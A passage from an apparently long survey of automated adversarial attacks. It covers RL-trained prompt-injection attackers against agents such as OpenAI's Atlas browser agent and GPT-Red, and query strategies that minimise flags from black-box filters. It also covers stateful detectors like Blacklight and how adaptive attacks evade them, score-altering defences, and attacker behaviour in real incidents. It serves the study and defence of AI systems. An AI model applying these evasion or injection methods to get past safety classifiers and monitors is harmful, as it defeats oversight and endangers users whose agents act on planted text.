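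Defenders already use these attackers to test their defences. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning*, trained agents on explanations of their own failures and then attacked them with RL-Hammer on InjecAgent. The attacks succeeded less than 20% of the time against these agents, compared with more than 60% against MetaSecAlign. But Yin and colleagues trained an RL-Hammer attacker that succeeded against MetaSecAlign 98% of the time on the same benchmark, so a better-trained attacker might also do much better against the new defence.

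### OpenAI's attacker for the Atlas browser

*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, December 2025) describes a language model trained by reinforcement learning to find attacks on the agent in ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser. This is the clearest use of such an attacker on a product. The agent can read pages, click and type for the user. It may come across planted instructions in any e-mail, document or web page, and it can send messages or move money.

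OpenAI gave three reasons for training its attacker with reinforcement learning. First, the harmful tasks take many steps and success becomes clear only at the end, which suits a method designed for delayed rewards. Second, training a frontier model directly means the attacker improves whenever OpenAI's models do. Third, the method can use a lot of computing power and resembles how human attackers learn by trial and error.

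The argument from delayed rewards is only half right. Reinforcement learning can work with a reward that comes late, but as AutoInject and PISmith show, it struggles when the reward almost never comes. OpenAI's attacker gets more help than a final pass or fail, because it can test its ideas before committing to one:

1. While reasoning about an attack, the attacker proposes a text to plant.
2. A simulator runs the browser agent as if it had come across that text.
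3. The simulator returns the agent's full reasoning and all its actions.
4. The attacker revises the text and tries again, several times if necessary, before it submits a final version.

OpenAI doesn't show users the agent's full reasoning, so outside attackers have much less information than OpenAI does. This could matter a lot, since attackers in Kaneko and Baldwin's experiments needed far fewer queries when they could see the victim's reasoning. OpenAI intends to use this advantage to find attacks before others do. The attacks it finds are still ordinary text, and using them requires no special access, just as people could beat Go programs with a strategy that took grey-box access to discover.

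According to OpenAI, most earlier automated attacks produced simple failures, such as outputting a particular phrase or taking one unwanted action. OpenAI's own attacker could lead the agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps. In a published demonstration, a user asked for an out-of-office reply, and the agent sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. The attacker also found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's tests with human attackers or in outside reports.

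OpenAI then trained the agent against the attacks that still worked on it and released the retrained version to all Atlas users. It also used records of the attacks to improve its monitoring and other protections outside the model. The December report shows that the attacker found real weaknesses, but OpenAI didn't publish a measurement of how much retraining reduced successful attacks. OpenAI expects that prompt injection will probably never be fully solved.

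### GPT-Red and the next model

In July 2026, Wallace and colleagues published measurements for GPT-Red, a later OpenAI attacker. GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5 and trained by a form of self-play in which the attacker and defender both kept learning. It could change one piece of material in the defender's task, such as an e-mail or a search result, and test its changes with a limited number of queries. GPT-Red earned a reward if the defender took the action the attack aimed for, and the defender earned one for resisting and finishing its task.

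In smaller experiments, attackers from late in training did better than early ones against nearly every version of the defender. This is encouraging because self-play can also go in circles, as in rock-paper-scissors. When only the attacker learned, it became good at beating the defender it trained against, but it did worse against others and was more likely to collapse onto one kind of attack.

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. After that training, GPT-Red succeeded in less than 4% of attempts against GPT-5.6 in scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection contest, with OpenAI's protections outside the model switched off. GPT-5.6 did less well on strong attacks and kinds of task that Wallace and colleagues had kept out of its training, where it resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks.

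The 4% success rate is for GPT-Red after training against models up to GPT-5.5. GPT-Red could adjust its texts to GPT-5.6 during the test, but it had not trained against the finished model. In the Go experiments, KataGo also learned to beat each adversary it trained against, then lost to new ones. A harder test would be to freeze GPT-5.6's weights and train a new attacker against it.

### Reinforcement learning against simpler search

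At equal budgets, reinforcement learning usually helps against models that are hard to attack, but a well-designed search often does as well or better against easy ones. Most comparisons don't count the queries used in training. Yoon and colleagues gave every method 50 queries per request. PAIR is a search in which a language model revises its prompt after each reply, and FlipAttack applies one fixed transformation to every request.

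| Victim | RLbreaker | TrailBlazer | PAIR | FlipAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 37% | 96% | 76% | 56% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99% | 100% | 84% | 100% |
| Qwen3 14B | 90% | 97% | 52% | 87% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4% | 85% | 47% | 52% |

RLbreaker beat PAIR on two of the four victim models and lost to it on the other two. FlipAttack, which involves no learning, beat RLbreaker on three of the four. TrailBlazer did better than RLbreaker, but its advantage came from using a record of earlier attempts, which a search method can also keep.

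Hu and colleagues made a cleaner comparison. Their attacker learned only during the attack, so there was no earlier training to leave out. Their method, Red-TTT, divides 120 attempts into small groups and adjusts the attacker's weights after each group, mainly to favour the best texts. It discards these adjustments before the next request. The control made 120 attempts with fixed weights. Each cell below shows the control's success rate, followed by Red-TTT's.

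| Victim | Plain attacker | Jailbreak-R1 | Rewriting method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 49% → 66% | 64.5% → 77% | 77% → 86% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27.5% → 47.5% | 47% → 70% | 54% → 72% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 49% → 71.5% | 75.5% → 92.5% | 86% → 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27% → 44% | 58.5% → 76.5% | 56% → 70.5% |

Learning during the attack helped in all 12 cases and raised the average from 55.9% to 72.4%. The order stayed the same when an independent judge scored the plain attacker's results. But the gain was fragile. On Llama 3 8B, the standard GRPO advantage gave 50%, about the same as no learning, and grouping the attempts differently also removed the benefit.

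The table also shows that Jailbreak-R1, trained earlier and run with fixed weights, did far better than the plain attacker, an untrained model of the same size. But a published rewriting method, run with the same untrained model, beat Jailbreak-R1 on three of the four victims. Good attack design therefore made up for the lack of training, and the two can be combined.

Chen and colleagues compared AutoInject with their own version of Nasr and colleagues' evolutionary search, whose code was not public. AutoInject scored 42.5% to the search's 40% on one small open model, and both scored 35% on another. On GPT-5-nano, with the same attacking model and number of queries, AutoInject scored 36.57% and the search 13.9%. But AutoInject without training or the comparison score, which amounts to simple repeated attempts, had reached 17.4% there, so their version of the search may have been a weak baseline.

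The choice of attacking model probably explains some of this. Chen and colleagues used a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and Hu and colleagues used one with 7 billion. In Hu and colleagues' tests, PAIR succeeded much less often than independent attempts by the same model. Wallace and colleagues found the opposite with a far stronger attacking model. A small model apparently can't make good use of feedback in its prompt, so it gains more from training. Attackers who can rent a frontier model but can't train it have less to gain from switching to a small model they can train.

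*Agent Against Agent* (2026) reports that a search agent that stores what it learns succeeded every time against three victims on InjecAgent. It matched the best results of RL-Hammer and PISmith without training an attacker for each victim. The benchmark is too easy to show which method is strongest, since all three methods succeeded at or near 100% of the time. On the harder tests against MetaSecAlign, Yin and colleagues report that PISmith succeeded more often than the search methods and needed fewer queries in total.

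The best comparison between strong models comes from Wallace and colleagues, who gave GPT-Red and a GPT-5.5 not trained to attack the same tools and ten data-theft tasks. For the same amount of generated text, the two made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept finding attacks. Training GPT-Red took about as much computing power as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. That can be worthwhile for a developer who will use the attacks to train its next model, but rarely for someone who needs only one successful attack.

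## What queries cost, how attacks are detected, and what happens outside the laboratory

Most of the experiments so far count every query equally. That suits an attacker who pays a fixed price per query, but not one trying to get a forbidden picture past a social network's filter. Each time the filter recognises the picture, the network may slow down, suspend or ban the account. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) therefore counts flagged queries separately, meaning those the defender's system marks as suspicious or forbidden.

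### The price of a flag

If an ordinary query costs 1 and a flagged query costs $c$, the whole attack costs

$$\text{cost} = N_{\text{ordinary}} + c\,N_{\text{flagged}}.$$

Suppose attack A makes 10,000 queries and the filter flags 4,000 of them, while attack B makes 40,000 and the filter flags 600. By raw query count, B is four times as expensive. The two attacks cost the same when

$$6{,}000 + 4{,}000c = 39{,}400 + 600c,$$

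which gives $c \approx 9.8$. Above that, B is cheaper.

| Cost of a flagged query | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| 10 | 46,000 | 45,400 |
| 100 | 406,000 | 99,400 |
| 1,000 | 4,006,000 | 639,400 |

Debenedetti and colleagues estimated $c$ for social networks from rules that Meta and X published in 2023. Meta restricted an account for a day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten, but let users upload 1,000 photos to a single album. X allowed 2,400 posts a day and suspended accounts after "repeated violations", which the researchers took to mean five to ten. They concluded that one flagged query is as bad for an attacker as 1,000 to 10,000 ordinary ones. This is an educated guess, because the networks disclose little about how their filters work. At the other extreme, someone attacking a program on their own computer has no account to lose, so $c$ is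 1.

### Attacks that avoid flags

Label-only attacks have many of their queries flagged because they work along the decision boundary, where about half of all small changes land on the wrong side. Debenedetti and colleagues counted a query to an ImageNet classifier as flagged if it still got the label the attacker wanted to avoid. By that rule, 50% to 84% of the queries in existing attacks were flagged, with the Boundary Attack highest. Score-based attacks are shorter, but a larger share of their queries is probably flagged, since they usually start from the forbidden image itself and almost every query is flagged until they succeed.

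To reduce the number of flags, Debenedetti and colleagues changed how the attacker finds the boundary between an acceptable image and the forbidden original. HopSkipJump repeatedly halves the gap, which takes about ten queries if there are 1,000 small steps between the two images, and the filter flags about five of them. The attacker could instead start at the acceptable image and move one step at a time until the first flag. This takes about 500 queries on average, but only one is flagged.

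The same structure appears in a well-known puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall. With only one egg, you must try every floor from the bottom up. With two, you can go up about 32 floors at a time until the first egg breaks, then use the second to check the floors in between. For 1,000 floors this takes at most about 64 drops, so an attacker who can tolerate two flagged queries instead of one saves hundreds of queries.

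This changes which attacks look efficient. A yes-or-no test at the boundary gives the attacker one bit, and half of these tests trigger a flag, so the attacker gets two bits per flag. Measuring a distance in 1,000 steps gives about ten bits per flag. HopSkipJump relies mostly on yes-or-no tests. An older attack, OPT, measures the distance to the boundary in many random directions, which wastes queries but suits the one-egg method. RayS, the third attack in the table, flips the direction of the change in one rectangle of pixels at a time and keeps the flips that bring the boundary closer.

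| Attack | Flagged queries, original | Flagged queries, modified | Increase in ordinary queries | Modified version is cheaper when $c$ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RayS | 244 | 103 | 3.4 times | 1.4 |
| OPT | 4,975 | 686 | 352 times | 390 |
| HopSkipJump | 953 | about 610 | 1,419 times | 3,300 |

The last column is calculated from the other numbers and the cost formula. The rows are not directly comparable, because RayS limits the change to each pixel while the other two attacks limit the Euclidean length of the whole change. Across all the tests, the modified attacks drew between 1.5 and 7.3 times fewer flags than the originals. For RayS, this is clearly worth the extra queries. One version, which searched in two stages and stopped early when it found a big enough improvement, used 8% fewer ordinary queries than the original. The modified HopSkipJump needs more than a million ordinary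 queries per image, which is worthwhile only if $c$ falls within the guessed range and not near its lower end.

Debenedetti and colleagues also tried RayS on a commercial detector of sexual images, using 200 pictures. The original attack made 225 queries, and the detector flagged 172 of them. The modified version made more queries, 311, but the detector flagged only 79. Under a rule like Meta's, which restricts an account after seven violations, the first attack would use up 25 accounts and the second 12. The changes to the images were large enough to notice, partly because the detector accepted only ordinary image files, which round off very small changes.

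These attacks limit the number of flagged queries but ignore the number of ordinary ones. *Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025) shows why this is a problem. A modified attack may make a million ordinary queries for every 100 flagged ones. If X bans an account after ten violations, the 100 flagged queries would get ten accounts banned. But posting a million ordinary queries at 2,400 a day per account takes more than 400 account-days, so an attacker who wanted to finish in a day would need more than 400 accounts.

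Their method works for any value of $c$. The attacker searches for the boundary by dividing the gap in the ratio $1:c$ instead of in half. With $c = 9$, the attacker next tests a point a tenth of the way from the acceptable image to the forbidden one. If the boundary is equally likely to be anywhere in between, one test in ten is flagged. The method is ordinary halving when $c = 1$ and approaches the one-egg method as $c$ grows. At $c = 1{,}000$, halving costs about 2.5 times as much as their method.

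They also changed how HopSkipJump estimates a direction. The attacker moves the centre of the cloud of test images slightly into the acceptable region, so that fewer of them are flagged, and gives the flagged answers more weight to make up for their rarity. The two changes lowered the total cost by up to 40% compared with earlier attacks. The gain is moderate, but it doesn't depend on assuming that one kind of query costs nothing.

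### Comparing each query with earlier ones

The attacks in the previous sections send long runs of nearly identical images, which ordinary customers rarely do. A filter that judges each image separately can't detect this pattern, so stateful detection compares each query with earlier ones to spot an attack in progress.

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, built the first such defence for adversarial examples. It works as follows:

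1. A neural network turns each image into 256 numbers, so that images which look alike get similar numbers. Chen and colleagues trained it on rotated, shifted and brightened copies, because plain pixel distance would treat a slightly rotated copy as a new image.
2. The service stores these numbers for each account.
3. For every new query, it finds the 50 most similar earlier queries from the same account and averages their distances.
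4. If the average is below a threshold, the service cancels the account.

The defence's threshold was set to flag 0.1% of ordinary images. In tests on CIFAR-10, the Boundary Attack triggered 288 detections before it produced one adversarial example, and label-only NES triggered 6,377. Both attacks triggered a detection about once every 51 queries. The defence cannot detect attacks more often than this, because it needs 50 earlier queries for comparison and clears its memory after each detection.

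Chen and colleagues then looked for ways round their own defence. The best one altered each query so that it looked different to the detector but usually kept its label. It succeeded 76% of the time and triggered 97 detections. They also worked out what an attacker with a single account would have to do to avoid detection, even if the attacker knew which queries would trigger it. If the service kept queries for 100 hours, the attacker would have to wait 100 hours 97 times, which is more than a year. If it kept the last 10,000 queries, the attacker could displace them by sending unrelated images, but at Google's prices the whole attack would cost about $1,500 instead of $20. Storing the numbers would cost the service less than a cent per user each month.

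Because the memory belongs to one account, an attacker can spread queries over many accounts and keep each account's history looking normal. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) therefore compares queries across all accounts. The system rounds the pixel values coarsely, cuts the image into overlapping segments and turns each segment into a short code with a one-way function, which is hard to reverse. It keeps 50 of the codes as the image's fingerprint. Nearly identical images share most of their codes, and a lookup table finds matches quickly however many queries the service has stored.

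Blacklight detected most attacks after two to six queries, and the Boundary Attack after fewer than 40 on average. It refuses to answer the suspicious query instead of closing the account, so the attacker gains nothing by opening another one. Attackers who continued after detection succeeded 78% to 100% of the time against the 2019 defence, but never against Blacklight.

However, *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes adaptive attacks that succeeded almost 100% of the time against four stateful defences, including both of these.

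Stateful detection also can't catch an attack that needs almost no queries. Images computed on substitute models may work at the first attempt, and so may Square Attack's opening stripes. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, ran Square Attack 100 times against a CIFAR-10 classifier with a Blacklight detector, and the attack fooled the classifier before being detected in 24 runs. With a classifier trained to resist adversarial examples, that number fell to 13, because the attacker had to make more queries, which gave the detector more chances to catch the attack.

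Chen and colleagues recommend the same combination. They trained a classifier on adversarial examples from several other models, which reduced the success rate of one strong transfer attack from 59.1% to 16.4%. But the classifier's error rate on ordinary images rose from 7.8% to 14.6%.

*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, reports that an automated search got past two deployed safety classifiers using only feedback on whether each query was flagged. The search took 660,000 queries for one classifier and 800,000 for the other, on accounts exempt from bans. It drew so many flags that Davies and colleagues recommend monitoring across interactions.

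### Accusing honest users

Some honest customers also send similar images, such as several shots of the same scene. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, a service that handles a million ordinary queries a day would wrongly flag 1,000 of them. Chen and colleagues accept that a real service may need a lower rate. The harm also depends on how the service responds, since closing a customer's account can be much worse than refusing one query.

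Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, studied how far a defender can reduce false accusations without missing attacks. Suppose the detector computes features $H(x)$ for each image and flags two images whose features are within $\tau$ of each other. If the attacker adds noise $\delta$ to an image, the detection rate and the false positive rate are

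$$\alpha_{\text{det}} = P\big(\lVert H(x+\delta) - H(x)\rVert \le \tau\big), \qquad \alpha_{\text{fp}} = P\big(\lVert H(x_1) - H(x_2)\rVert \le \tau\big),$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are two unrelated ordinary images. A larger $\tau$ can only raise both rates, and a smaller one can only lower both.

Hooda and colleagues turned this into a ceiling on the detection rate. Let $K_U$ and $K_L$ be the most and the least by which the features can stretch the distance between two images, and let $M$ be the average distance between two ordinary images. The false positive rate limits how large $\tau$ can be:

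$$\tau \le \frac{K_U M}{1-\alpha_{\text{fp}}}.$$

The features stretch the attacker's noise by at least $K_L$, so the detector can catch only noise no longer than $\tau/K_L$. Putting the two together gives

$$\alpha_{\text{det}} \le P\left(\lVert\delta\rVert \le \frac{K_U}{K_L}\cdot\frac{M}{1-\alpha_{\text{fp}}}\right).$$

If the defender lowers the false positive rate, the right-hand side falls, and so does the ceiling.

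The proof is sound but has little relevance to ordinary attacks, because the ceiling drops well below 100% only if the attacker's noise is larger than the typical distance between two unrelated photographs, and noise in these attacks is far smaller. The experiments are more informative. Hooda and colleagues tested Blacklight and a similar defence, PIHA, on up to a million images from each of two collections. At every noise level, detecting more attack queries meant flagging more ordinary images. Larger noise made the trade-off worse, and on ImageNet both defences did badly once the noise in each pixel value exceeded about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

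### Scores that mislead

A service can also make the attacker's feedback less useful by hiding the scores, but some customers need them. Several defences therefore alter the scores and leave the top label unchanged. The simplest method is to add random noise, but an attacker can average it out by repeating queries.

A 2022 defence called AAA (short for "adversarial attack on attackers") changes the scores in a fixed way. It works on the margin $L$, the correct class's lead over its closest rival, which the attacker is trying to reduce. In the simplest version, the service reports

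$$D(L) = 2\lfloor L/\tau\rfloor\,\tau + \tau - L,$$

where $\tau$ is now the width of an interval and $\lfloor L/\tau\rfloor$ is $L/\tau$ rounded down. With $\tau = 6$, the service reports a true margin of 5 as 1, and a true margin of 1 as 5. An attacker who has nearly succeeded therefore seems to be doing worse and turns back.

An attacker who suspects this can aim for a higher reported margin. A second version of AAA uses a wavy curve, which makes the reported margin misleading in some places and correct in others. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) describes an attack that gets past this version too, by switching direction whenever it stops making progress. The paper's own defence makes the reported margin jump between a rising line and a falling one many times within each interval, so the attacker can't tell which direction is right.

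The tests of the defences used Square Attack and three adaptive variants, with up to 2,500 queries per image. The table shows how many images one ImageNet classifier, RegNet-Y, still classified correctly after the attacks. The tests used only images that RegNet-Y had classified correctly with no attack and no defence.

| Defence | Standard Square Attack | Worst of the four attacks |
|---|---|---|
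| None | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| Random noise in the input | 53.8% | 53.8% |
| AAA, simple version | 79.9% | 17.5% |
| AAA, wavy version | 61.7% | 41.5% |
| Dashed Line Defense | 76.4% | 66.3% |

The simple version of AAA looks like the best defence in the first column and the worst in the second. Dashed Line Defense holds up much better, but Fu and colleagues chose the attacks themselves and based all four on the same search. They also acknowledge that it does nothing against label-only attacks, because it never changes the label. At best, a defence of this kind removes the advantage that scores give the attacker.

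*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) goes further by using the classifier's own gradients. The defence chooses the returned scores so that the gradient an attacker would reconstruct from them points away from the true one. With 1,000 queries per image and a limit on the change to each pixel, Square Attack's success rate on a CIFAR-10 classifier fell from 99.4% to 30.7%. On a vision transformer for ImageNet, it fell from 97.9% to 33.8%, though the wavy version of AAA lowered it further, to 26.7%.

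When an attacker takes a small step in a random direction, there is a $\theta/180$ chance that the altered scores give the wrong answer about whether it helped, where $\theta$ is the angle in degrees between the two gradients. At 90 degrees the answers are no better than chance. At 180 degrees every answer is wrong, but this is useless as a defence because the attacker can reverse them all. On ten CIFAR-10 images, the average angle was about 25 to 28 degrees, so roughly 15% of answers about small steps would be wrong. An attacker who moved in a direction 28 degrees off would still make 88% of the normal progress per step, so the angle doesn't easily explain such a large fall in success.

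Javeri and colleagues also tried two adaptive attacks on the vision transformer. The better one succeeded 30.1% of the time, compared with 33.8% for the ordinary Square Attack. If the tests used the same limit on the change to the image, the adaptive attacks were weaker than the attack they were supposed to improve, and a better adaptive attack may well succeed more often.

The defence also makes the scores less useful to honest customers. On average it moved about 29 percentage points of probability from some classes to others, roughly twice as much as AAA. Customers who use only the labels wouldn't notice, but those who use the scores to send uncertain cases to a human reviewer would.

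### What attackers do outside the laboratory

Many security researchers doubt that criminals use such optimisation at all. Giovanni Apruzzese and five co-authors summed up this view in the title of a 2022 paper, "Real attackers don't compute gradients". One co-author, Hyrum Anderson, had led the 2018 work on the malware agent. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) notes that Apruzzese and his co-authors could not identify a single attacker who had computed gradients to fool a real system.

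They also examined a phishing-page detector in live use. According to Eykholt and colleagues, they found only a few inputs that seemed designed to fool the model, and none came from a published attack method. The phishers had blurred or cropped images and misspelt words.

Records of real incidents support the same conclusion. Eykholt and colleagues discuss four cases from MITRE ATLAS, a public collection of attacks on AI systems.

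| System | Who found or used the weakness | What made it possible |
|---|---|---|
| Clearview AI's facial recognition | Security researchers | A badly configured server exposed code and credentials |
| Proofpoint's e-mail filter | Security researchers | The e-mails revealed the model's scores |
| Kaspersky's malware detector | The company's own researchers | Users could query the model freely |
| A Chinese facial-recognition check | Tax fraudsters | The app accepted faked images without limiting attempts |

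Only the last case involved criminals, and Eykholt and colleagues describe it as closer to brute force than to a designed attack. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews cases from the same collection and finds that academics carried out some of them without malice, so it is unclear who would want to repeat those attacks maliciously.

Eykholt and colleagues also object that research papers often give the attacker unrealistic access. Their main example is a 2023 attack on a system for detecting improper access to hospital records. The attacker, a doctor or nurse, has full access to the detection model. Even in the version with partial information, the attacker must know about 30% of the hospital's record requests in a week, or about 24,700 requests. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day would know about roughly 140 that week.

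Attackers also seem unlikely to have the access they need in network-intrusion detection. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) notes that outsiders normally can't query these detectors, and considers simple changes that need no feedback the most practical attack. It cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the absence of real gradient attacks and adds no newer evidence on this point.

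This supports only limited conclusions, because an attacker can optimise without computing gradients. None of the query attacks in the earlier sections needs access to a gradient. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that a real attacker could replace the gradient with random trial and error, which worked at least as well as the gradient in Hofer and colleagues' prompt-injection test.

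Incident records also miss the attacks that matter most, because a detector raises no alarm when an altered file gets past it, and the victim may never learn why the detector failed. The phishers' methods may reflect weak defences more than their abilities. As long as blurring a logo works, attackers have no reason to send thousands of queries to find something better, but they might change their methods if detectors could handle the easy tricks.

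The person who uses an attack also doesn't have to be the one who found it, as human wins against Go programs showed. A criminal could use a method that someone else had published or sold, and an investigator would see no sign of optimisation.

Companies could look for some of these attacks in their own query logs. A search against a live service leaves long runs of similar inputs even when the last one succeeds, and Eykholt and colleagues found such runs easy to detect when the attacker made no effort to hide them. The logs would not contain a search that the attacker ran on a substitute model or on their own copy of the program.
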